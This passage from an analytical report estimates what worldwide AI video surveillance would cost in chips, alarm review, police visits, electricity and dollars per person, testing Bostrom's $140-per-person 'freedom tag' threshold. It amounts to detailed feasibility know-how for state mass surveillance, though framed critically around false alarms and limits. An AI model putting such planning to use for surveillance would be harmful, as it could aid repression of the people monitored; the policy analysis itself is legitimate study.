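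Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive Once, Escalate on Demand*, measured this effect on robot-manipulation videos. With a history of 64 frames, rewatching took nine tenths of the large model's computing. They avoided the rewatching by converting the small model's internal record of the video into a form the large model could use. This reduced the cascade's total computing by 28 to 47 percent and kept accuracy within about one percentage point. Giving the large model a written summary worked less well, even after they trained it to use one, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on text notes as a system's memory.

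An operator could also group flagged pictures into incidents and have the large model rewatch the history once per incident. At one incident per person per day, the model would need only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

### Measured savings and losses

The largest published savings in computing come from narrow tasks. *NoScope* (Kang, Emmons and colleagues, 2017) describes cascades with up to three stages: a motion detector, a small network trained to find one type of object from one camera, such as buses on a street in Taipei, and a general object detector for uncertain cases. The cascades ran hundreds to thousands of times faster than the general detector alone, while staying within 1 to 5 percent of its accuracy. But the best cascade for one video almost always performed poorly on another.

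Zheng and colleagues tested a broader task, finding anything abnormal. Their small model compares each frame with written rules about what is normal in that place, and a 7-billion-parameter model examines the frames it flags. They measured accuracy as the chance that the system rates an abnormal frame as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On a test set in which 1 percent of frames were abnormal, the large model alone took 14.6 hours and scored 84.2 percent. The two models together took 0.69 hours, about 21 times faster, and scored 82.7 percent.

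The savings would probably be smaller with real footage. The researchers made abnormal frames rare by copying normal ones, and the copies added almost nothing to the large model's work. A copied frame may look motionless to the motion detector, whereas real people keep moving while doing nothing of interest. The accuracy score also doesn't show how much the system misses. At its working settings, the system caught 48 percent of abnormal frames on one set of campus videos and 41 percent on another. It could still detect an event by catching some of its frames, but a short event has few frames to catch.

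*Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (Puech, Thuau and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the trade-off between missed anomalies and computing cost. A filter small enough to run on a laptop selects which videos to send to a larger model. A more sensitive setting cut missed anomalies from 29.3 to 22.9 percent and raised the share of videos sent from 51.4 to 57.9 percent. About half the test videos contained a crime or an accident, and the figures imply that the filter sent 33 percent of the normal videos at the first setting and 40 percent at the second. Nearly all everyday footage is normal, so the large model would have to examine about that share of all footage.

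A cascade tuned to one site can do much better. In *MonitorVLM-v2*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one for four months on ten cameras in an underground mine. A small detector scanned for people once a second, and a 2-billion-parameter model checked the footage that contained them against 35 safety rules. The system found 89 confirmed violations, while inspectors watching the same cameras for 18 hours a day found 32. It made seven incorrect identifications, about one per camera every six months.

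The system found 25 of the 32 violations that the inspectors identified, or 78 percent, so it probably missed roughly one in five of all violations. It had been trained on some 13,000 events from the mine's own cameras and refined with corrections from inspectors, and nobody could prepare a system that carefully for every home and street in the world.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. Live facial recognition, which police use to compare passing faces with a watchlist, is an example. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, cameras in the London district of Croydon scanned more than 470,000 passers-by and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at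 London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones.

The error rates were similar, but less than 1 percent of alerts were false in Croydon, while all of them were false at the stations. This was because more people on the watchlist walked past in Croydon, which police had chosen because it was a crime hotspot. A system looking for would-be mass murderers among eight billion people would have a far lower share of real targets than either place.

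Suppose the system raises one false alarm per person per month, and each of Bostrom's 8,000 potential attackers also sets off one correct alarm a month. That makes 8 billion false alarms and 8,000 correct ones, so about one alarm in a million is correct.

Even one false alarm per person per month is a demanding standard. At the sampled-image grade, a person appears in about 263,000 pictures a month, so the whole system could make only one such mistake in that many pictures. Facial recognition has reached a similar rate, roughly one in 250,000 to 300,000. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts in a year for more than three million faces, while BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, covering the force's own report, gives 10. But matching a face to a photograph is a much better-defined task than judging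 whether someone is preparing a crime.

Detectors of unusual behavior have done far worse. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested simple detectors that learn what normal footage looks like and found that they did no better than chance on cameras they had not learned from. When set to catch 90 percent of abnormal frames, they typically flagged nearly nine in ten normal frames, or about 32,000 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. These detectors are much weaker than current vision models, and counting every frame as a separate alarm inflates the total. The result still suggests that a filter that works on one camera may be useless on another.

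Raising an alarm only after detecting an event in several frames greatly reduces false alarms. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), such checks were the main reason false alarms for fire fell from 52 percent to 4 percent. They also delay the alarm and can suppress a correct one if the event is very short.

Proving that false alarms are rare takes a lot of footage. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested a detector of camera tampering on nine hours of video and got no false alarms. That result shows only that the rate is probably below 7.9 per camera per day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one a month would take three months of footage with no false alarms, and the footage would have to show lives like those of the people the system will watch.

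### Reviewing the alarms

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the amount of labor depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

| False alarms | Worldwide per day | Eight-hour shifts per day |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 pictures | 69 billion | 720 million |
| One per person per day | 8 billion | 83 million |
| One per person per month | 260 million | 2.7 million |
| One per person per year | 22 million | 0.23 million |

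If the system raises one alarm per person per month, reviewing them would take 2.7 million shifts a day, or about 3.8 million reviewers working five days a week. That is less than a tenth of the number of full-time officers the world would have at East Germany's staffing ratio. Each person monitored would require one hour of review a year, for a total cost of $40 billion at $5 an hour. A system that made one mistake in every thousand pictures could not rely on human review.

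A stronger AI could do most of this work. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters examined the 360 pictures from the hour before each alarm. Handling 260 million alarms a day would take about 280,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of what the sampled-image grade already uses. Renting them would cost about $5 billion a year. If the model settled 99 percent of the alarms, human reviewers would need only 27,000 shifts a day for the rest.

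An AI reviewer could also look beyond the original footage by searching other video for specific behavior, or by calling the person to ask what is going on. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report that intelligence officers can now run such searches, looking for two men handing over a bag, for example, or a vehicle passing the same spot repeatedly.

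A specially trained model can be a better reviewer than a general-purpose one. In tests by Wu and colleagues, their specially trained 2-billion-parameter model chose the right safety rule, or correctly chose none, in 70 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without that training. Newer models would probably do better, but if the footage doesn't show what is in a box, no reviewer can find out by looking again. The reviewer also never receives events that the filter missed, and it will wrongly dismiss some real alarms. Stanley warns of models just reliable enough that people stop checking their results.

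### Sending someone in person

Some alarms require a visit, and there is no good estimate of how many. More footage or a phone call could show that a gun is a toy or that a scene is from a film. Someone might have to go in person to check a suspicious package, a locked room or a person who doesn't answer.

Police drones give a rough idea of how many visits machines could handle. In FAA's *Drone Debrief*, the founder of a Texas police drone program reports that drones alone resolve 24 to 25 percent of emergency calls. The Fresno Bee's *Calif. Police Department Expands Drone Program to Assist Officers* (2026) puts the share in Fresno at about 20 percent of 275 calls. Drones might resolve a larger share of AI alarms, since many would be false and a quick look would settle them. Police drone programs are spreading quickly, and the digital-rights group EFF counts more than 1,000 American public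 safety agencies that had federal permission to run them by February 2026.

If AI review settled 99 percent of 260 million daily alarms and drones settled a quarter of the rest, officers would still have to make about 2 million visits a day. If each visit took two officers one hour, the visits would fill half a million shifts a day. If AI review settled only 90 percent of the alarms, the visits would fill 5 million shifts a day, nearly twice the labor of having people review every alarm at a desk.

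Broken sensors would add visits that better AI could not prevent. At the 15 percent yearly loss rate assumed earlier for worn cameras, 3.3 million would break or disappear every day. Most owners could collect a replacement themselves, but until they did, the operator could not tell whether they had lost the camera by accident or were trying to escape monitoring.

In Croydon, the availability of officers limited the surveillance more than the cameras did. According to the Metropolitan Police, the cameras run only when officers are nearby to act on alerts. There were 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of operation, which implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or roughly 2 percent of the time. Correct alerts also take up officers' time. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex got 61 alerts,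 all correct, from 180,000 scanned faces. At that rate, scanning everyone in the world once a day would produce 2.7 million correct alerts daily.

### Deterrence and prevention

How many misses an operator can accept depends on whether it wants to deter people or stop them. Deterrence relies on fear of being caught, so the system can miss most offenses as long as people don't know which ones it will miss. An operator could interpret a random 1 percent of the pictures from the sampled-image grade, using about 60,000 H100-equivalents. If that gave it a 1 percent chance of noticing any one offense, someone who offended every day would have a 97 percent chance of being caught within a year.

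The Croydon pilot offers weak evidence of deterrence. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier, but the police reported no comparison area, and the arrests may have reduced crime by removing offenders.

Fear of punishment would not stop Bostrom's 8,000 would-be attackers, so a system meant to prevent their attacks has to catch nearly all of them. If it missed one in 8,000, it would let through one attack on average. For a 90 percent chance of no attacks, it could miss no more than about one in 76,000.

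All five steps have to meet that standard. A sensor must capture the act, the filter must flag it, the model must classify it correctly, the reviewer must believe the alert, and someone must arrive in time. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the system still misses about 390 of the 8,000. Zheng and colleagues designed their filter to keep more than 95 percent of abnormal frames, which is good for ordinary policing, but a filter that missed 5 percent of attackers would let 400 through.

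The acceptable miss rate also determines how often the system must take pictures. If a handover lasts two seconds, a camera that takes a picture every ten seconds has a 20 percent chance of capturing it, while a camera that takes one every second will always capture it. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy in recognizing hand actions was stable down to about one picture a second and fell sharply below that. At one picture every four seconds, the model failed to recognize about 6,600 of more than 22,000 actions.

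Reducing misses also requires a larger model or a filter that discards less. In the *Cerberus* test, using the large model on everything raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and took 21 times as long. That much extra computing would not be worthwhile for deterrence, but someone trying to prevent every attack might have to accept it.

The table shows how much the computing required varies with the purpose of the monitoring. The settings are illustrative, and nobody has shown that the one that needs the most computing would miss fewer than one attack in 8,000.

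| Purpose | Acceptable misses | Pictures and models | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter everyday offenses | 99 percent | A random 1 percent of pictures taken every ten seconds, 3-billion-parameter model | 0.06 million |
| Catch many repeated or lengthy offenses | About half | One picture every ten seconds, 3-billion-parameter model, with 1 percent going to a 100-billion-parameter model | 8 million |
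| Prevent every catastrophic attack | Fewer than 1 in 8,000 | One picture every second, 30-billion-parameter model, no filter | 606 million |

Prevention takes 10,000 times as much computing as deterrence in this comparison, and 12 times the world's stock of AI chips.

The requirement would be easier to meet if attacks took a long time to prepare. If the system had a 50 percent chance of detecting the preparations each day, independent of the other days, only one plot in 16,000 would go undetected for two weeks. An operator could then use slower cameras and smaller models. But the daily chances are unlikely to be independent. If a plotter works in a room without a camera, or has learned which behavior the filter ignores, the system will probably miss the preparations every day.

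## Electricity needed, compared with present supply

The fourth premise is that the electricity to run the system exists, or that power companies could supply it. It does exist for the three cheapest grades, of which the sampled-image grade would use the most, about 0.6 percent of the world's electricity. The full-video grade would use nearly 5 percent with worn cameras and 16 percent with fixed ones. Giving each person a dedicated chip would take more than three times the electricity the world now uses.

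### Power per chip

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. Those chips equal about 20 million H100s in computing power, so each H100-equivalent needs about 1.5 kilowatts of facility power.

Two other calculations give higher figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an earlier estimate that 15 million H100 equivalents draw over 10 gigawatts. If that covers only the chips, adding the same overhead gives 1.7 kilowatts each. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), AI-focused data centers used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts. The stock of chips roughly tripled that year, so perhaps 9 million H100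 equivalents were running on average, at 2 kilowatts each. But those data centers also contain ordinary servers and older chips that Epoch AI's count leaves out.

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which lowers the average power per H100-equivalent. Data centers' power requirements have roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky's Epoch AI guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). At that rate, the 30 gigawatts would become about 60 by the end of 2026. With computing capacity growing 2.6-fold to about 52 million H100-equivalents, the average would be just under 1.2 kilowatts. The estimates below keep 1.5, which is probably a little high for a system built today.

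### Electricity for each grade

The 6 million H100-equivalents needed for the sampled-image grade, at 1.5 kilowatts each, would draw about 9 gigawatts and use about 80 terawatt-hours a year. The full-video grade would draw 91 gigawatts and use 800 terawatt-hours a year.

Based on the power figures given earlier, each person's phone uses an average of 0.7 watts. At the higher grades, each person also wears a camera that sends its images through the phone, which adds 0.3 watts for still pictures or 2 watts for video. The sensors at the sampled-image grade therefore use 1 watt per person, or 70 terawatt-hours a year for eight billion people.

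Network electricity is the least certain part of the total. If the world's telecommunications networks use roughly 300 terawatt-hours a year to carry the 8.8 zettabytes that ITU estimates, they use about 34 watt-hours per gigabyte. The table assumes only 10 watt-hours for each extra gigabyte, because masts and routers draw much of their power even when they carry little traffic, and new equipment is more efficient. For storage, it assumes that data is kept for 30 days on 20-terabyte drives that draw 10 watts each, including a share of the power for servers and cooling.

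| Terawatt-hours a year | Sensors | Networks | Storage | Inference | Total | Share of world use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Watts per person, in brackets | 10 watt-hours per gigabyte | 10 watts per drive, 30 days | 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent | | 28,600 terawatt-hours |
| Location | 49 (0.7) | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | 49 | 0.2% |
| Audio, with a large model reading the transcripts | 49 (0.7) | 5 | 0.2 | 34 | 88 | 0.3% |
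| Sampled-image | 70 (1) | 25 | 1 | 80 | 176 | 0.6% |
| Full-video, worn cameras | 189 (2.7) | 315 | 11 | 800 | 1,315 | 4.6% |
| Full-video, ten fixed cameras per person | 3,500 (50) | 315 | 11 | 800 | 4,630 | 16% |
| Dedicated-AI, worn cameras | 189 (2.7) | 315 | 11 | 105,000 | 106,000 | 370% |

The row for fixed cameras assumes that the operator sends and interprets only the best view of each person. The totals leave out the electricity needed to manufacture the devices and to run the picture encoder, which would raise the inference figures for pictures and video by about half.

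About 4.5 billion people already own and charge a smartphone, so less than half of the 49 terawatt-hours for phones would be new demand. The location grade would therefore add only about 20 terawatt-hours.

If each extra gigabyte of traffic took the full 34 watt-hours, the networks for the full-video grade would use about 1,070 terawatt-hours, more than the computing. Filtering at the camera would reduce both. With the savings Zhang and colleagues measured in smart glasses, inference would take about 250 terawatt-hours instead of 800, and the networks about 40 instead of 315. The worn sensors would still use 189, bringing the total for the full-video grade to roughly 480 terawatt-hours, or 1.7 percent of world electricity use.

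Interpreting the pictures entirely on the device would move the electricity use to the wearer's battery. A data center's chips would draw about 0.45 watts per person at the sampled-image grade, not counting cooling and other overhead. If a phone's chip were equally efficient, the phone would use nearly two thirds more power than it does now. At the full-video grade, the chip would draw 4.5 watts and drain the battery within a few hours.

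### Cameras that use more than the computers

Ten fixed cameras per person at 5 watts each would draw 400 gigawatts around the clock. That is more than four times what the computing would draw at the full-video grade and 44 times what it would draw at the sampled-image grade, so a more efficient AI model would hardly change the total.

More efficient cameras would reduce the electricity needed. Most of the 80 billion cameras would be in empty rooms at any moment. If each one ran a fifth of the time and otherwise used half a watt to detect movement, average power per camera would fall to 1.4 watts and the total to about 980 terawatt-hours a year, which is still more than inference would use at either grade.

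The cameras' load would be spread out. At fifty watts per person, they would use 1.2 kilowatt-hours per person per day, compared with average consumption in the European Union of about 17, according to Our World in Data. Most European homes and offices could power the cameras from existing sockets.

### One chip per person

The dedicated-AI grade's eight billion H100-equivalents would draw 12 terawatts, 3.7 times the world's current average electricity use of 3.3 terawatts. Each person's chip would use 36 kilowatt-hours a day, which is about twice the average European's consumption and equal to the average American's, including each person's share of industry and offices.

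An AI system that reasoned about each person only occasionally would need far less electricity. A request to an AI agent that reasons at length uses about 50 watt-hours, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate cited by Our World in Data. One such request per person per day would take 146 terawatt-hours a year, less than the sampled-image grade. One per person per hour would take 3,500 terawatt-hours a year, as much as the fixed cameras.

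### Present supply and its growth

The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), which forecasts 30,700 for 2027. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency expects demand to grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. The full-video grade would need up to 14 months of that growth with worn cameras, or more than four years of it with fixed cameras. The dedicated-AI grade would need 96 years of growth.

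Solar power alone should add about 600 terawatt-hours of generation in 2026, and the sampled-image grade would use less than a third of that.

The IEA estimates that all data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 in 2030. Inference at the sampled-image grade would use a sixth of the 2025 total, or about half of what AI-focused data centers used that year. Inference at the full-video grade would use 1.6 times the 2025 total.

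These statistics are rough. The financial-data company S&P Global puts data centers' use in 2025 at 788 terawatt-hours, almost exactly what inference at the full-video grade would need. Our World in Data attributes nearly two thirds of the difference between this figure and the IEA's to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, and says much of the rest is probably due to different methods. The projections are also rising slightly. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, citing the IEA's November outlook.

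The sampled-image grade would need 9 gigawatts, more than New Zealand's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at 7 gigawatts. The full-video grade would need 91 gigawatts, about three times the peak demand of New York State. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the present trend continues, so AI companies may be using that much power within a few years for purposes unrelated to surveillance.

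### Checking the estimate against measurements

The estimate for inference implies that reading one token takes about 11 millijoules of facility energy. A millijoule is a thousandth of a joule, and a joule is one watt for one second. The figure comes from dividing 1,500 watts by the number of tokens an H100 running the 3-billion-parameter model reads each second, about 132,000.

Laboratory measurements of energy per token can be hundreds of times higher. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports 6,741 millijoules per token for a 3-billion-parameter model on an H100 and 4,093 on the newer H200. At the H100 figure, the sampled-image grade would need 47,000 terawatt-hours a year, far more than the world's electricity supply.

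In the measurement, the H100 chip handled one short request at a time, which left it far from busy. Its typical power reading across the settings tested was 312 watts, less than half its 700-watt maximum. A surveillance system would mostly read pictures, which keeps a chip much busier. The 80 terawatt-hour figure depends heavily on keeping the chips full. An operator that sent each picture to a chip separately, to get the quickest answer, would lose much of that efficiency.

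Small models may save less electricity than the chip counts suggest. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) tested ten open models on a machine with four H100s and found that a 70-billion-parameter model used 7.3 times as much energy per token as a 1-billion-parameter model. The method used here would predict 70 times as much. The same tests support counting only active parameters, because Mixtral, which uses only part of its network for each token, took about as much energy as an 8-billion-parameter model that uses all of its network. Efficient serving software reduced energy per token by 25 to 40 percent.

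Commercial AI services operate at a scale closer to that of a surveillance system. Google reported in 2025 that the median text query to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, estimates a median of 0.34 watt-hours per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters running on H100s. It also finds that estimates based on conditions unlike those of a large commercial service can be 4 to 20 times too high. Interpreting one person's pictures at the sampled-image grade would take 27 watt-hours a day, about as much as 110 Gemini queries. The full-video grade would take as much as more than 1,100 queries.

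The model writes a lot in those queries, so a query about a long document is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimates that a query with 7,500 words of input, or roughly 10,000 tokens, takes about 2.5 watt-hours, which is 0.9 joules per token. The method used here gives 0.38 joules per token if the model has 100 billion active parameters. Part of the difference is the energy for writing the answer, but the comparison still suggests that inference could take up to twice the electricity shown in the table, or about 160 terawatt-hours for pictures and 1,600 for video.

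Epoch AI estimates that processing a document ten times as long would use 40 watt-hours, 16 times as much. Long inputs use more energy per token because the model has to relate each part to everything before it. A surveillance model that kept hours of pictures in memory would use more energy per token for the same reason.

The estimate for reviewing alarms is more robust. Reviewing one alarm per person per month would take about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which would use 3.7 terawatt-hours a year. If each review used 50 watt-hours, the IEA's figure for a reasoning agent, the same 260 million daily reviews would use 4.7 terawatt-hours a year.

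### Why a small share can be hard to get

Nine gigawatts is about 0.3 percent of the world's average electricity use, but nobody can buy that much in one place. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts. The largest AI site in Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* had 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, so the sampled-image grade would need nine sites of that size and the full-video grade would need 88.

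Each site needs a grid connection, which often takes longer to get than the building takes to construct. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the number of proposed projects is straining planning systems and delaying grid connections, and that gas turbines and transformers have become harder to obtain. The backlog of orders for transformers, which change the voltage between the power line and the building, was already growing between 2020 and 2024, according to the IEA.

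Some companies avoid the wait by generating power on site. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The sampled-image grade would need 65 data centers of that size. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses, so 9 gigawatts of computing would need 12 to 15 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity. The agency expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers worldwide by 2030. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, and a new buyer would have to wait behind existing orders.

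Money would solve part of the supply problem. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 80 terawatt-hours cost $8 billion a year, while renting the chips costs $106 billion. Ostrovsky argues that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. A government could also move its own project to the front of the queue for grid connections and permits, but it couldn't make a turbine factory double its output in a year.

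### Local concentration

Data centers tend to cluster, so they can use a much larger share of local electricity than of the world's. They use about 5 percent of electricity in the United States but more than a quarter in Virginia, and more than 20 percent in Ireland. In Britain, the 140 proposed data centers could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many will never be built, but each application takes up planners' time and may hold a place in the queue for a grid connection.

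A system that watched only one country's residents would be much easier to connect to the grid than a worldwide one. For Britain's roughly 69 million people, computing at the sampled-image grade would take about 80 megawatts, less than xAI's first gas-powered site. Full video would take about 800 megawatts in Britain, less than 2 percent of the country's peak demand, compared with 3.9 gigawatts in the United States and 16 in China. The worldwide system would strain local grids mainly if a few countries interpreted everyone else's recordings. This is likely, because those countries have most of the chips.

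Continuous monitoring also rules out getting connected to the grid sooner by agreeing to shut down when demand peaks. Grids have to meet demand in their busiest hours and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if American data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, by partly shutting down during the busiest hours, the grid could accommodate 76 gigawatts of new demand. That cut equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. An AI company could postpone a training run, but shutting down a real-time surveillance system would leave people unwatched at hours they could predict. The operator could instead take pictures half as often during the peak, which would halve the computing but make brief events easier to miss.

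### Competing for the same data centers

Monitoring would have to compete with existing customers for new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-center power in 2024 and again in 2025. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese report on the IEA's November outlook, fewer than 100 large AI projects need a total of 50 gigawatts. The full-video grade would need nearly twice that for inference alone.

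A lack of chips or memory could delay construction even where power is available. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least through 2027. It judges that such bottlenecks have made the fastest growth scenarios less likely in the near term, despite record investment.

A government that wanted to start quickly could take over data centers that already have chips and power. The sampled-image grade would need about 15 percent of the roughly 60 gigawatts that the world's AI chips now require, and it could start without new grid connections, but current users would lose that capacity. For the full-video grade, taking over all the world's AI data centers would supply only about two thirds of the power needed, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The government would have to build the rest or filter the video first.

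## The total cost per person and Bostrom's 140-dollar threshold

The fifth premise is that some government, or group of governments, could afford the system. Bostrom set the best-known threshold for affordability, about $140 per person per year. At mid-range prices, the sampled-image grade would cost about $90 and the full-video grade about $400.

### The tag and the condition attached to it

In Bostrom's thought experiment, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view,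 or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom claims that if the annual cost of monitoring one person this way fell to around $140, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He does not estimate that the system costs $140, and the paper contains no cost breakdown.

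Some readers have missed the condition. For example, a news article reposted on a mailing list as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* gave $140 as the price of one tag. That system would be much cheaper, since a $140 tag that lasted 3.2 years would cost $44 a year, but this would not cover transmitting the data, interpreting it or employing officers.

Readers also disagree about whether the tag is a proposal. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, several people object that Bostrom only analyzes the idea, and the essay's author replies that Bostrom's paper recommends worldwide surveillance if certain inventions are possible. Bostrom gives no overall verdict in the paper. He writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, partly because they are well known, and warns readers not to conclude that the downsides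 are weak.

### Checking the 1 percent

Whether $140 comes to less than 1 percent depends on how one measures the world economy. Converting each country's output into dollars at purchasing-power parity gives a larger total than using market exchange rates, because it accounts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. The table uses GDP from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and population from *World Population Prospects 2019* (2019) and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

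| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.7 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Cost at $140 each | $1.08 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
| Share of GDP at market exchange rates | 1.22% | 0.92% |
| Share of GDP at purchasing-power parity | 0.77% | 0.52% |
| Price at which the cost is 1% of GDP, market rates | $115 | $152 |
| Price at which the cost is 1% of GDP, purchasing-power parity | $183 | $268 |

The claim was therefore true in 2019 only at purchasing-power parity, but by 2026 it is true on both measures. A newer forecast changes little. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) takes a world total of just over $128 trillion from the IMF's October outlook, which makes the share 0.91 percent.

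Inflation accounts for part of the improvement. If dollar prices have risen by about 30 percent since 2019, $140 then is equivalent to $182 now. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to 1.2 percent of world GDP at market rates, the same share as before.

Market exchange rates are the better measure for most of this system because chips, cameras and hard drives cost roughly the same in Lagos as in Los Angeles. Purchasing-power parity suits the wages of officers and repairers, which are a small part of the total.

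### The yearly bill

The total cost per person has six parts: devices, their electricity, the network, storage, inference, and the work of reviewing alarms and responding to them. Dividing each device's price by the average lifespan worked out earlier gives its annual cost, so a $54 phone that lasts 4.1 years costs $13 a year. Only the devices' electricity is counted separately, because network prices, storage prices and the rent for data-center chips already include power. Power accounts for about $1 of the $13 per person that inference costs at the sampled-image grade.

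Most of the prices below are assumed round numbers. The price of sending a gigabyte is the least certain, because nobody has built a network for uploads on this scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | $30 | $54 | $100 |
| Worn camera, including delivery | $60 | $110 | $210 |
| Basic connection, per year | $1 | $10 | $50 |
| Each gigabyte sent | 1 cent | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| Recordings kept | 30 days, one copy | 30 days, two copies | One year, two copies |
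| Inference | Rented chips, after filtering | Rented chips, no filtering | AI companies' list prices |
| False alarms per person | One a year | One a month | One a month, with more visits |

The high price for a connection is roughly what customers pay for a basic data plan in low- and middle-income countries. In the low estimates, filtering records sound only when someone is speaking, discards half the still pictures as repeats, and cuts video by as much as Zhang and colleagues did with their smart glasses. For the dedicated-AI grade, the chip rents for $1, $2 or $2.60 an hour.

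In the middle case, AI and drones settle most alarms at the rates assumed earlier, and officers visit the rest. At $5 an hour, review and response cost less than $2 per person per year. In the high case, a person reviews every alarm, and AI and human reviewers together rule out only 90 percent of visits, which raises the cost to $14.

The next table gives the middle estimates, in dollars per person per year.

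| | Location | Audio | Sampled-image | Full-video | Dedicated-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 13 | 13 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Electricity for the devices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Network | 10 | 13 | 26 | 207 | 207 |
| Storage | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Inference | 0 | 6 | 13 | 133 | 17,520 |
| Review and response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 35 | 90 | about 400 | about 17,800 |

Inference is the largest item only at the dedicated-AI grade. The phone accounts for half of the cost at the location grade, and at the audio grade the phone and the network cost about the same. At the sampled-image grade, the worn camera costs $35 a year, more than twice as much as inference on its pictures. For full video, the largest item is sending the data, at 5 cents per gigabyte. At 1 cent per gigabyte, the total would drop to about $240 and inference would be the largest item.

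| Grade | Low | Middle | High | Middle estimate for eight billion people | Share of 2026 GDP at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | $9 | $26 | $89 | $0.2 trillion | 0.2% |
| Audio | $10 | $35 | $180 | $0.3 trillion | 0.2% |
| Sampled-image | $37 | $90 | $540 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| Full-video | $78 | $400 | $4,200 | $3.2 trillion | 2.5% |
| Dedicated-AI | $8,800 | $17,800 | $23,800 | $142 trillion | 113% |

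The location grade meets the $140 threshold even when every price is high. Audio and sampled images meet it in the middle case but exceed it at list prices, which account for $79 of the high estimate for audio and $315 of the high estimate for sampled images. Full video meets it only with heavy filtering. The dedicated-AI grade would cost more than everything the world produces.

List prices for video vary even more than the table suggests. The ACLU's figure for Gemini was equivalent to $876 a year, but *Gemini can now natively embed video, so I built sub-second video search*, which announces a search tool, puts the cost of indexing footage at about $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 a year for one uninterrupted stream. The tool skips chunks in which nothing moves, which makes security footage much cheaper to index, but a camera on a walking person rarely records a still scene.

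Bostrom's tag would cost more than the full-video grade because it has several cameras. Four streams instead of one would raise the middle estimate to about $1,400. The thought experiment also allows wearers to take the tag off in places that already have adequate sensors, including most indoor spaces and vehicles. A fixed camera costs about $50 a year with installation, upkeep and electricity, so three per person would cost about $150, which exceeds the $140 threshold even without the cost of interpreting the images.

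Ten fixed cameras per person, with one stream interpreted, would cost about $850 a year. Commercial prices are far higher. According to a16z's *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, written by an investor in the camera company Flock Safety, homeowners' associations were paying $2,000 to $3,000 a year per camera. Ten cameras at that price would cost more than the world's average GDP per person of about $15,800.

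False alarms could push any of these totals over the $140 threshold. At $5 an hour, $140 buys 28 hours of human review a year, or less than five minutes a day. If each person set off one false alarm a day and each alarm took five minutes to review, the review alone would cost $152 per person a year.

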